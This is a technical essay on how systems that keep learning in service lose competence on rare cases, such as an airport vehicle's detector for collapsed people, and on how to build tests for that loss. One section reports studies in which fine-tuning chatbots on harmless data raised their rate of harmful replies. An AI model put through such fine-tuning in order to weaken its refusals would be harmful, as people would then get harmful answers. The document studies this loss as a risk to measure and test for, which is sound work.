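The uncertainty controls how far the next reading can move the estimate. If the input had been 1 at every encounter, the uncertainty would have settled at 0.001, and a reading that was wrong by 1 would have moved the estimate by about 0.001. After ten days without input, the uncertainty is 22, and the same bad reading moves the estimate by 0.96. If the reading is right, the system relearns the case almost at once, but if a wrong label or a noisy sensor makes it wrong, that single reading replaces almost all of the earlier estimate.

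A routine reading can also cause a large change in the estimate. After 20 days without any signal, the uncertainty is about 490,000. Suppose the next routine reading has a component of 0.01 in the unused direction and an error of 0.1. The algorithm assigns nearly all of the error to the parameter with the greatest uncertainty. Because that parameter is multiplied by 0.01, it has to change by almost 10 to account for the error. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, name this sensitivity to measurement noise as a main consequence of windup. Goel and colleagues leave sensor noise out of their examples, but in one of them rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic still make the estimate diverge.

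Ordinary gradient descent doesn't track uncertainty, so it has no windup. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, has a mild form of it because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. With Adam's usual settings, the first nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros produces a step of about three times the learning rate, almost regardless of how small that gradient is.

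### Persistent excitation and bursting

Control theorists call data persistently exciting if every stretch of some fixed length contains at least a minimum amount of information in every direction. This condition prevents windup. Goel and colleagues give an example that fails it because two inputs always rise and fall together. The true parameters are 0.4 and 1.4, but the data fix only their sum, 1.8, so an estimate that starts at zero settles at 0.9 and 0.9. It correctly predicts every reading in which the inputs move together. If the first input appeared alone, the estimate would predict 0.9 times that input, while the true value would be 0.4 times it.

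They also prove that, for noise-free data with fixed true parameters, the error on incoming readings shrinks to zero whether or not the data are persistently exciting. Small prediction errors in service are therefore no evidence that the parameters are right.

Rare examples have to arrive within the algorithm's memory to help, so meeting the condition formally isn't enough. If a person lay in the road exactly once every 100,000 encounters, the vehicle's data could satisfy the definition. But the theorem's limit on the uncertainty would then contain λ^100,000, and at λ = 0.999 that limit is around 10⁴⁶, which is too large to be useful in practice.

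In adaptive control, poor excitation can lead to bursting, in which a system runs quietly for a long time, swings violently, and then calms down again. Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) shows that several widely used estimation algorithms can behave this way. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), Anderson listed bursting among several failures whose causes had not been immediately apparent, and considered practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted.

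Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, argues that the problem comes from minimising recent error, so a better algorithm with the same aim would still have it. In a one-parameter version of his proof, the true parameter is 1. For a long time the input is 0.01, and a disturbance adds another 0.01 to each reading. The readings are all 0.02, which is what a parameter of 2 would produce without the disturbance, so the estimate moves to 2 and fits the data perfectly. When an input of 1 arrives, the prediction is 2 and the truth is about 1. A smaller disturbance can cause the same error if the input is also smaller. This is a worst case, because the disturbance exactly matches the effect of a wrong parameter. It shows that the algorithm can't rule out such a failure, but gives little indication of how often one would happen.

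Tsakalis also considers what happens when the world changes while the data are uninformative. The estimator is then "blind" to the change, and the error appears all at once when the input changes direction. Of the four failures described earlier, this is the one where the case has changed and the system has forgotten nothing, but the service record before the failure would look the same as if it had forgotten.

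Bursts can have causes other than a lack of excitation. In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström produces them in a very simple controller by leaving a constant force out of its model. In one setting, the estimate settles at 2.4 when the true parameter is 1.5, although the output is exactly right. With other settings, this equilibrium is unstable and the system bursts repeatedly. Noise that enters the parameters can also cause bursts.

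*Preventing bursting in adaptive control using an introspective neural network algorithm* (2014) lists leakage, the control engineers' counterpart of weight decay, among the usual methods against weight drift and bursting. Leakage stops an unused weight from drifting by pulling it steadily towards zero. This brings back an earlier problem, because a rare case may need that weight to have a different value.

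Directional forgetting is a more precise remedy. Goel and colleagues apply the forgetting factor only in directions where the new reading carries more than a set amount of information. Lai and Bernstein's method discounts only the part of the record that the current input bears on. For example, a reading with inputs (1, 1, 0) gives information only about the sum of the first two parameters. Lai and Bernstein prove upper and lower limits on the uncertainty without assuming persistent excitation, so windup can't occur.

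This is an advance for anyone who uses recursive least squares, but it does not prevent the other ways that routine data can damage performance. In the two-weight model, an algorithm that keeps w₂ at −1 while routine data move w₁ to 2 still gets the rare case wrong by 1. It also cannot detect a change in a parameter that affects none of the readings.

### Why the average hides the loss

If the detector's accuracy on people lying down fell from 99% to 0%, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.99 divided by 100,000, or about 0.001 percentage points. One fewer routine mistake in every 100,000 encounters would cancel that out. Even without such an improvement, if overall accuracy were near 99%, the drop would stand out from chance only after about 400 million encounters, which would take one vehicle more than a thousand years.

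The average also shapes what the system learns. Suppose both cases depended on a single weight, and the routine case needed it to be 2 while the rare case needed it to be 0. Training to minimise the average squared error would push the weight towards 1.99998, where that error is lowest. This value is almost exactly right for the routine case but wrong for the rare one.

Averages over time hide failures in a similar way. Tsakalis notes that engineers often judge adaptive controllers by root-mean-square error, which can look good even when bursts of error occur. An error of 1 that lasts for 10 steps in 100,000 contributes only 0.01 to that measure. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) showed that measuring average performance only at the end of each task also misses temporary drops that occur when the system starts learning a new one.

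### Regret, overall and by group

Online-learning theory measures success by regret, which is the learner's total loss over all rounds so far minus the total loss of the best single predictor, chosen with hindsight from a given set. Many algorithms come with a proof that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret shrinks towards zero. A supplier might reasonably offer such a proof as evidence that a system learns safely.

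Low regret doesn't guarantee good performance on rare cases, partly because the best single predictor may be bad at them. For example, suppose two fixed detectors are each tested on the same 100,000 encounters, one of which is with a person lying down. Detector A makes 1,000 routine mistakes and misses the person, while detector B makes 1,100 routine mistakes but detects the person. A makes fewer errors in total (1,001 versus 1,100), so it is the best detector in hindsight, and a learner that copied it throughout would have zero regret.

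A regret bound also permits many more errors than there are rare cases. For a choice among N predictors over T rounds, a typical bound is about √(T × log N), leaving out constants. With ten predictors and 100,000 encounters, that is about 480 extra errors, and missing the single person lying down could easily be one of them. The bound grows more slowly than the number of rare encounters, so it would eventually rule out missing every one, but at 1,000 encounters a day this would take about 63,000 years.

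Another measure, adaptive regret, is the worst regret over any unbroken stretch of time. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) defines it alongside regret for separate groups. Adaptive regret would show a week of poor performance, but most weeks include no person lying down, so the regret for a week would usually include no errors on that case.

Group regret is more useful here. *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (Deng, Hsu and Liu, 2024) defines it by comparing the learner with the best predictor for a given group, counting only the rounds that belong to that group. An encounter can belong to several groups, such as "night" and "wet surface", and the aim is low regret on all of them at once. A learner that copied detector A would have a group regret of 1 on any group containing only that person.

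One way to achieve this is to use "sleeping experts", which are predictors that may abstain. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) develops the approach for decisions such as loans, where each demographic group should get predictions nearly as good as those of the best rule available for it. The algorithm keeps a score for every expert and follows those that are not abstaining, in proportion to their scores. It typically updates only those experts' scores, so an expert that predicts only on wet nights keeps its score through a dry summer. By contrast, a neural network shares weights across situations, so training it on routine data can change its predictions for rare cases.

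The bound on extra errors for a group is about √(T(g) × log N), where T(g) is the number of rounds in that group and N is the number of experts. This is far tighter than a bound that depends on all the rounds, but it is still weak when the group is tiny. With ten experts and one encounter, it allows 1.5 extra errors, which is no restriction. After 100 encounters, it allows about 15. One vehicle would need 27 years to have 100 encounters, while a fleet of a hundred vehicles that pooled their data would need about 100 days.

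The method also has several requirements, and some of them are hard to meet on an airfield:

- The groups must be recognisable before the prediction. The vehicle can tell that it is night and that the road is wet, but whether the shape ahead is a person lying down is the very thing the detector has to work out. "People lying down" therefore can't simply be one of the groups.
- Some expert must be good at the group, since the bound only compares the learner with the experts it has. A frozen copy of the approved detector could serve. An expert that goes on learning could itself forget.
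- Somebody has to supply the right answer afterwards. If staff investigate every stop but never check the encounters that the detector passed as clear, the feedback is one-sided. Blum and Lykouris have three results for one-sided feedback, each with a cost. One becomes impractical with many groups, another has an error term that grows with the total number of rounds and can swamp a small group, and the third has a weaker bound in terms of the group's own size.

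Blum and Lykouris's method needs a list of groups. Deng and colleagues avoid the list by using an optimisation routine that searches a family of groups, which would suit an operating domain with billions of combinations. Their guarantee is also weaker for rare groups. In the simplest setting they consider, one of the results they use has an error term divided by the group's probability. For a group with a probability of 1 in 100,000, getting that term below 0.1 would take more than 10¹⁸ examples, ignoring constants. Real systems may well do much better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, so the assurance would have to come from tests.

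The same ideas can be applied to periodic retraining. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) describes a procedure that creates an expert for every pair of a predictor and a group, runs a sleeping-experts algorithm over the collected data, and converts the result into one predictor. That predictor chooses at random among its components but no longer changes, so a tester could examine it before release.

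Even when a system meets every requirement, its regret is averaged within each group, so it can still fail on rare cases there. Nearly all encounters on a wet night are with carts, cones and people on their feet, and a detector could have low regret on wet nights while missing everyone who had collapsed. Giving the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, however rare collapsed people are, does not reliably solve this. Blum and Lykouris prove that when groups overlap, there are situations in which no single rule can come close to the best available performance on every group by that measure.

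## What experiments show about the loss of rare-case competence

Interference, weight decay and the discounting of old data can all damage performance on a rare case, but a two-weight model can't show how large the damage will be in a real system. Experiments with game-playing agents, driving models, malware detectors and chatbots give a better idea of its size. None followed a detector through a year of work like the baggage vehicle's, so their numbers are more useful for comparing kinds of system than for predicting the loss in a particular one.

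### Learning to avoid a disaster and then forgetting it

Reinforcement learners stop encountering a disaster once they have learned to avoid it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) used deep Q-networks (DQNs) to show that these learners can then repeat the disaster. A DQN estimates the total reward that would follow each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent stores its experiences in a replay memory, and the network trains on random samples of them.

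The main test was a deliberately simple game. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and on each turn moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward is the player's position, so it is highest near the top, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the game ends. The solution is to move right when below some height and left when above it. The DQN soon learned this and avoided falling. With more training, however, it began always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 moves. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN eventually kept failing at a constant rate, although a perfect solution exists.

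Lipton and colleagues attribute this to changes in the training data. Once the agent avoids the edge, safe experiences gradually replace the falls in its replay memory. If its estimates near the edge then drift upwards, nothing corrects them. Keeping every experience only delays the problem. If an agent falls 100 times in its first 10,000 moves and never again, falls make up 1% of its memory then but only 0.001% after ten million moves, the same as the proportion of people lying down among the vehicle's encounters.

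To test a remedy, they gave some agents a second network, which estimates the probability F that a disaster will follow within a few moves. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states from separate stores, and it never discards the dangerous ones. Its estimate lowers the value that the DQN learns for a risky action:

training target = reward + γ × (best estimated value of the next state) − λ × F(next state)

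Here γ discounts future rewards and λ sets the size of the penalty. On the hill, with λ at 40, every agent with this "intrinsic fear" stopped falling within 14 runs. The ordinary DQNs were otherwise identical, so the result supports the explanation. The benefit was less consistent in Atari games. In Asteroids the fear network reduced the number of lost lives, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as without it, while scoring more points.

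The penalty could also make an agent avoid useful actions. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear network, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε, where ε is the chance that the best policy is near danger. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.001, that limit is 0.04. If ε were 0.1, the limit would be 4, which is not a useful guarantee because the largest possible reward is 1.

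Lipton and colleagues found that replaying disasters more often did not improve on the ordinary DQN. They give no figures for this test, but suggest that the agent needs warning of the states that lead up to a disaster. The Cart-Pole results fit that suggestion, because some agents with five moves' warning kept failing, and the researchers extended the warning to 20 moves. A developer's statement that a system replays its accidents is therefore not enough to show that it will remember how to avoid them.

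Lipton and colleagues used small networks, with one hidden layer of 128 units in the two simple tasks, and designed the hill to provoke forgetting. They also counted failures during learning, which can't fully separate forgetting from the general instability of Q-learning with neural networks. When a DQN falls, it stores the fall in its memory and can relearn from it. The baggage vehicle's detector may learn nothing from missing a collapsed person, and people collapse on the airport road at the same rate however good the detector is.

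*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) describes the same problem in a different kind of learner, a network that learns which areas are off limits. Once the agent stops going near a forbidden area, updates based on other areas can make the network classify it as permitted again. According to the paper, this doesn't happen on a small grid where the system adds each forbidden square to a permanent list.

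### How long old experience protects a skill

Whether a replay memory helps depends on what it contains. In *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2015) tested a learning robot controller in simulation and on real hardware. They found that training could fail if the stored experiences covered too narrow a range of states and actions. Experiences far from the best way of doing the task were particularly important, and a competent controller produces few of them.

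De Bruin's thesis, *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, connects the problem to a gradual reduction in exploration. In one experiment, random exploratory movements were wearing out a two-jointed robot arm, so the researchers reduced them after every episode. The arm's data then narrowed towards its usual movements, as a system's data do in routine use. The memory could hold six episodes. In two training runs it kept the latest six, and in two others it kept the first three and the latest three. After 40 episodes, both runs that kept the early data had produced a useful controller, while the other two had failed completely. The difference was large, but it comes from only four runs on one arm.

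Keeping the oldest data is not always best. De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, found no selection method that worked in every situation. A leading method, which keeps many experiences and favours those with large prediction errors, clearly beat random sampling from recent episodes on one control task but did clearly worse on another that looked very similar. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) reports that a memory that is too small or too large can harm learning. A memory that worked on one system may not work on another, so a tester should ask for results from the system being tested.

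A recent parking simulation shows the effect of losing old data more directly. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park in perpendicular spaces, then in spaces at two diagonal angles, and finally in parallel spaces, with 500,000 steps on each. They compared the algorithms PPO, which learns only from its newest data; SAC, which has a replay memory of a million steps; and Drama, which learns a model of its surroundings and trains in that model.

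PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after training moved to the first diagonal angle. SAC began to forget only around step 1.25 million. By then, new data had replaced half of the perpendicular parking data in its memory, but the remaining half still made up a quarter of its training data. A memory that sampled the vehicle's encounters evenly would contain only about one example of a person lying down in every 100,000, which would give far less protection against forgetting.

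Nolle and colleagues measured the overall loss as backward transfer:

backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of (final performance − performance just after learning the task)

With PPO, success on earlier tasks fell by about 90 percentage points on average (−0.904). When the agents practised all four tasks in random order, they did about as well as agents trained on a single task. The networks could therefore hold all four skills at once, and the order of the data caused the loss.

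The four tasks differ only in the angle of the parking space, so similarity to the current task did not protect the old skill. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relationship between task similarity and forgetting as unquantified in reinforcement learning. A tester can't assume that a system will keep its competence in a rare case just because the case resembles a common one. However, the parking agents switched abruptly between tasks, and each task was common while they trained on it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how fast a skill fades when nearly all cases are alike and the rare case appears only occasionally.

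### Rare objects in driving scenes

Many researchers now build driving systems from vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words. These models first learn about a wide variety of things from general data, and developers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on driving data. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning makes the models worse at noticing unusual objects.

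They collected about 180,000 driving scenes from 15 sources and used a language model to list the elements in each, such as traffic lights, geese or police officers. They scored the rarity of each element e by how few images contain it:

r(e) = log((N + α) / (n(e) + α))

N is the number of images, n(e) is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that limits extreme scores. With 180,000 images, α at 1 and natural logarithms, an element in half the images scores 0.7 and an element in 18 images scores 9.2. The rarity R of a scene is the sum of these scores, with a correction for scenes that contain many objects:

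R = (sum of r(e)) × (k + 1) / (k × (1 − b + b × m/M) + 1)

Here m is the number of objects in the scene, M is the average number per scene, and k and b control the strength of the correction. If k is 1.5 and b is 0.75, a scene with the average number of objects keeps its full score, while one with twice as many keeps 69%. Mao and colleagues took the roughly 2,500 rarest scenes, checked them by hand and kept 1,000 for testing.

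The score measures rarity but not harm, so geese may count as much as a fallen motorcyclist. It also adds up individual elements, so it would miss a rare combination of common ones.

The researchers asked each model to name the noteworthy objects in a scene. A language model gave each object 1 point if the answer clearly included it, 0.5 if the answer was vague and 0 if the object was missing. The perception score is the average over all objects, shown below out of 100, and retention is a ratio:

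retention = perception score after fine-tuning / perception score before fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. The partial method, called LoRA, freezes them and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Model and size in billions of weights | Fine-tuning | Perception score before | Perception score after | Retention | Traffic-question score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
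| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 | Full | 36.8 | 23.6 | 64.3% | 28.7, 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 | Partial | 36.8 | 23.8 | 64.6% | 28.7, 22.3 |
| InternVL2, 1 | Partial | 35.6 | 20.0 | 56.2% | 20.9, 23.2 |
| InternVL2, 4 | Partial | 37.1 | 16.0 | 43.2% | 30.0, 23.9 |
| InternVL3, 2 | Partial | 50.8 | 30.8 | 60.6% | 31.5, 25.1 |
| LLaVA-OV, 0.5 | Partial | 26.2 | 18.6 | 71% | 33.7, 21.0 |
| LLaVA-OV, 7 | Partial | 43.3 | 25.1 | 57.9% | 35.9, 47.0 |

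Every model detected fewer rare objects after training on driving data. In three of the seven cases, the model's answers to traffic questions improved at the same time, so a developer who checked only those answers would have missed the loss. Mao and colleagues' method, which leaves the original weights unchanged, still retained only 79%.

The actual loss may be smaller than the measured loss. The models had to choose what to mention, and fine-tuning on driving questions may have taught them to give shorter or narrower answers. A model that no longer mentions the geese might still recognise them if asked. The main results also give retention only for rare scenes, so they don't show whether performance on common objects fell less. The choice of judge seems less of a problem, because the ranking of published driving models barely changed when other language models did the scoring.

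All this fine-tuning took place offline, in a few long training runs on large data sets, so the results apply to online learning only by analogy. They do show that a large, broadly trained model can lose a good deal of its ability to report rare objects while it learns the task it will be used for.

### Cases that one version caught and the next missed

A total score can also hide losses, because new successes cancel them out. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured this in detectors that need frequent updates because attackers keep changing their software. They counted negative flips, which are samples that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. The opposite change is a positive flip. When the old version is the best so far, the two rates give the amount of forgetting:

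forgetting = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

Suppose a detector catches 840 of 1,000 malicious apps, and after an update it misses 32 that it used to catch but catches 32 that it used to miss. Measured forgetting is zero, yet 32 known threats can get through again. Similarly, a detector at the airport might pass 90 of 100 staged scenes both before and after an update, even if its ten failures were scattered before the update and afterward are all the scenes with dark clothing at night.

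One of the researchers' data sets contained 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. They divided it into three-month batches, updated a small neural network after each one, and tested every version on held-out apps from all the batches so far. They repeated the procedure five times.

| Data or method used for the update | Malicious apps newly missed | Harmless apps newly flagged | Malicious apps detected |
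|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 1.16% | 0.23% | 87.1% |
| Newest batch only | 3.17% | 0.48% | 84.0% |
| Newest batch and a memory of 200 samples | 2.76% | 0.36% | 83.2% |
| Newest batch and a penalty on changing important weights | 3.38% | 0.47% | 83.9% |

Updating on the newest batch alone lowered the detection rate by only three percentage points compared with using all the data, but nearly tripled the rate at which known malware went undetected. The last three rows differ little compared with the variation in the results, so neither the small memory nor the penalty clearly helped. But in detectors that also had a penalty against negative flips, increasing the memory towards 1,000 samples cut those flips by nearly half.

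After an update on only the newest batch, the detector's classifications of malicious apps were almost seven times as likely to flip as those of harmless ones. The ratio was still five to one when the detector trained on all the data, so most of the gap probably arises because malware is harder to classify or because harmless apps outnumber it nine to one, rather than because forgetting falls mainly on the minority class.

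A tenth is also far from rare. In another test, 100 malware families arrived ten at a time and did not return, which is closer to a situation that doesn't come up in routine use. Negative flips were much more common in this test, at about 10% per update for one method and 19% for another. But telling 100 families apart is harder than separating malicious apps from harmless ones, so the absence of old families can't explain the whole increase.

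### Harmless data and harmful requests

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. When a business later fine-tunes a chatbot on its own harmless data, those data usually contain no such requests, so routine training omits the critical case. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested how this kind of fine-tuning affects refusals. They fine-tuned two models for a single pass through sets of ordinary questions and answers, sent them harmful requests, and had GPT-4 judge the replies.

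| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Every example in such data trains the model to answer helpfully, so the loss may resemble the effect of the rubber cable covers on the vehicle's detector. If so, the greatest danger comes from routine data whose correct response is the opposite of the one the rare case needs. The damage would also be hard to spot in the data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters can remove openly harmful training examples but let through harmless ones that weaken safety.

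Later experiments found the effect in other models and with narrower data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment or programming data made Llama-2 and Mistral easier to prompt into harmful replies. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), partial fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

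But harmless fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a control group trained on 100 ordinary examples had a harm score of 1.01 before training and 1.00 afterwards, possibly because so few examples changed the model too little to matter. Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples averaged in each update) generally made the effect worse, while more passes through the data did not necessarily do so.

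Protection against some kinds of harmful request also consistently weakened more than protection against others, in both models and with every data set. An average refusal rate would understate the loss in the worst-affected categories. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues that developers should limit how often a model's safety gets worse, rather than the average loss of safety. This is similar to counting negative flips in malware detectors.

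The main weakness of this evidence for judging online learning is that developers again trained the models offline. The models were also small by late-2026 standards or several years old. Still, the same kind of loss appeared across several model families and kinds of harmless data, which makes it the most widely repeated result here.

### Which systems forget less

Larger models did not reliably retain more rare-case competence in these experiments. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned two pairs of models, each from a single family, and in both pairs the larger model retained less. The InternVL2 model with four billion weights even ended up worse at noticing rare objects than the one with one billion. The larger LLaVA-OV model remained better than the smaller one because it had started so far ahead. Among published driving models, the larger version of RecogDrive retained 74% and the smaller one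 71%, while the smaller version of ImpromptuVLA retained slightly more than the larger one. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend, but a supplier who claims that a system is too large to forget needs evidence beyond its size.

Partial fine-tuning is no safer than full fine-tuning. In Mao and colleagues' direct comparison, the difference was negligible (64.6% for partial fine-tuning and 64.3% for full), although they write that partial fine-tuning preserves more knowledge. The partly fine-tuned model there also got worse at traffic questions, whereas the fully fine-tuned one improved.

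Variety in the training data looks more promising. Mao and colleagues found that published models trained on many sources generally retained more than those trained on a single source. RecogDrive, which used 13 data sets, retained the most, while several single-source models retained 31% to 54%. But the models also differed in their starting point and training method, and one that used three data sets retained only 30%. Buying data from more airports might help the baggage vehicle, but this evidence doesn't show that it would help with cases that are rare at every airport.

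The size and source of each update may matter more for online learning. In *Operational Adaptation of DNN Classifiers using Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that update in service from one or a few examples they have just misclassified. A low learning rate limited forgetting but kept the classifier from learning enough from the new examples, and tuning the rate still left significant forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, worked better. In Nolle and colleagues' parking test, the same method reduced PPO's average loss only from about 90 percentage points to 76 at best.

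The experiment by Ghobrial and colleagues comes closest to testing learning in service, but it used handwritten digits, with and without added noise, and assumed that somebody would supply the right label for every mistake. Neither condition holds for the vehicle. A more direct experiment would run a copy of the vehicle's detector through a year of logged encounters as it learns, and test frozen copies saved along the way on the same staged scenes. A second copy with learning switched off would show how much of any change came from learning.

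Until the airport has such results, it should treat its detector as high risk, because the detector updates after each encounter. Most encounters are routine, and some teach it to ignore dark shapes. The table rates the evidence for each feature as it applies to a system that keeps learning while in use, so a result that is well supported in its own setting may still get a low rating.

| Feature of the system | Effect on the risk | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
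|---|---|---|---|
| Routine data call for the opposite response to the rare case | Raises it | Qi and colleagues, *Unforgotten Safety* and *RefusalGuard*; no effect in the control group of *Safety Offset Learning* | Moderate: several models, all trained away from service |
| Updates use only the newest data | Raises it | Nolle and colleagues; Ghiani and colleagues | Moderate: consistent, but with small networks and separate batches or tasks |
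| Success at avoiding a danger removes it from the data | Raises it | Lipton and colleagues | Moderate for reinforcement learners, weak for detectors |
| Exploration declines, so the data become narrower | Raises it | De Bruin's thesis | Weak to moderate: large effect, few runs on real hardware |
| High learning rate or small batches | Raises it | Qi and colleagues; Ghobrial and colleagues on learning rate | Moderate, though a low rate also limits useful learning |
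| Replay memory with a substantial share of old cases | Lowers it | Nolle and colleagues; de Bruin and colleagues; no benefit from replaying disasters in Lipton and colleagues | Moderate: depends heavily on the contents |
| Training data from many sources | Probably lowers it | Mao and colleagues | Weak: the models differ in other ways |
| Rare case resembles routine work | Unclear | Nolle and colleagues | Weak: similar tasks still suffered large losses |
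| Larger model | No consistent effect | Mao and colleagues | Weak: four pairs of models |
| Partial instead of full fine-tuning | Almost none | Mao and colleagues | Weak: one direct comparison |
| Learned model of the surroundings | No clear benefit | Nolle and colleagues | Weak: one algorithm, three runs |

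## Building the rare-case test set

One vehicle encounters a person lying in the road only three or four times a year, so testers have to collect or create most of the cases, starting with those at the top of the list of coverage gaps.

### Where the cases come from

Hazard analysis can supply test situations that have never happened, because it starts from a harm and works backwards to the conditions that could produce it. For example, a person could be on the road because they collapsed, fell from a loader or knelt to pick something up, and the detector could miss them because the lens is wet or a parked cart hides their legs. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends deliberately testing failure paths, which are sequences of events that could end in an undesired outcome.

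Past accidents can supply other cases that nobody on the team would have imagined. Sparrow and colleagues mention two incidents in which a Tesla in its semi-autonomous mode ran into a stationary fire engine at 60 mph. The airport could turn these into scenes where a fire engine, a broken-down bus or a set of aircraft steps stands in a lane that is normally clear. The causes of the accidents were not yet known, so it would be wiser to vary the vehicle's colour, position and flashing lights, which would cover several possible causes, than to copy one accident exactly.

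Service logs contain sensor data from real conditions, and rarity scores like those of Mao and colleagues can help find unusual scenes in them. Testers also need incident reports or another sensor's data to find the people the detector missed. The vehicle that recorded a scene has usually learned from it already, but the recording is still a fair test of another vehicle's detector if the fleet doesn't share training data.

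Staged trials use the real road and sensors, and the tester knows the right answer. But they are slow, and a volunteer's safety should not depend on the detector alone. A human driver can drive past the volunteer and record the sensor data, and testers can later run any frozen copy of the system on the recording. A dummy is safer still, but has no body heat, which matters if the detector uses a thermal camera.

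Recordings are seriously limited because they test whether a detector recognises a person but not the rest of the encounter. If the detector would have slowed the vehicle 30 metres before the person, the recording still continues at the original speed. Simulation can test the whole encounter thousands of times a night without risk, if the simulated world is close enough to the real one.

### Searching for the edge of competence

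Most randomly chosen simulations are easy, so testers increasingly use software to look for hard ones. Haugh and colleagues describe the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which runs a system's decision software in a virtual environment and looks for conditions where the system performs badly or where small changes have large effects. The tool's developers, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, explain the search in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (2017), using a simulated underwater vehicle that has to cross a two-kilometre area and return before its battery runs out.

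1. Testers choose the factors to vary. In this example, they are the east and north positions of three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, which makes six factors.
2. The tool runs some simulations and scores each by whether the vehicle reached its goal and whether it got back.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried scenario and how uncertain the prediction is.
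4. It picks new scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply or the model is still uncertain, runs them and refits the model. It repeats this many times.
5. It groups the scenarios by outcome and looks for close neighbours with different outcomes. These neighbours lie on either side of a performance boundary, where a small change turns success into failure.
6. Testers run some of the boundary scenarios with the real vehicle and use the results to correct the simulation.

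If the baggage vehicle's detector recognises a person in dark clothing at 20 lux but misses the same person at 15 lux, the tool would run most of its scenes between those levels and few at 500 lux, where the detector always succeeds.

Boundary cases are useful for testing a system that keeps learning, because their results are likely to change first. If the boundary moves up to 25 lux, the 20-lux scenes start to fail while the bright scenes still pass. But a few failures at the boundary don't prove a serious loss, so the test set also needs scenes well inside the passing range, where a failure would be more alarming. The boundary also applies only to the version that the testers searched. Later learning may create a weakness somewhere else, which they can find only by repeating the search on a newer frozen copy.

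Mullins and colleagues tested the tool's efficiency on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew. On a function with two factors, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many samples as evenly spread sampling needed. Adding a third factor greatly increased the number required. In a separate test of step 5 on 15,000 samples of the three-factor function, one method found only 60.5% of the boundary cases, though it made no false identifications. A search over a dozen factors could therefore miss a whole boundary, and a search that finds no failures doesn't show that there are none.

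Testers should run a scenario near the boundary several times, because chance may make it pass on one run and fail on the next. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) lists uncertain sensors and random elements in decision-making among the causes of variable performance.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

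If a search is rewarded only for causing failures, it can nearly always succeed. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the system's lane at the last moment, when nobody could avoid it. Their method looks for the most likely failure instead. A reinforcement learner controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of pedestrians, and receives these rewards:

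- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose
- at the end, a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty for how far the system was from failing

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A failure that needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each has a total of about −6.9, while one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001 has a total of about −9.2, so the learner favors the first. The method treats the system as a black box and needs to control only the simulator's random numbers, so it would work on a neural network that nobody can interpret.

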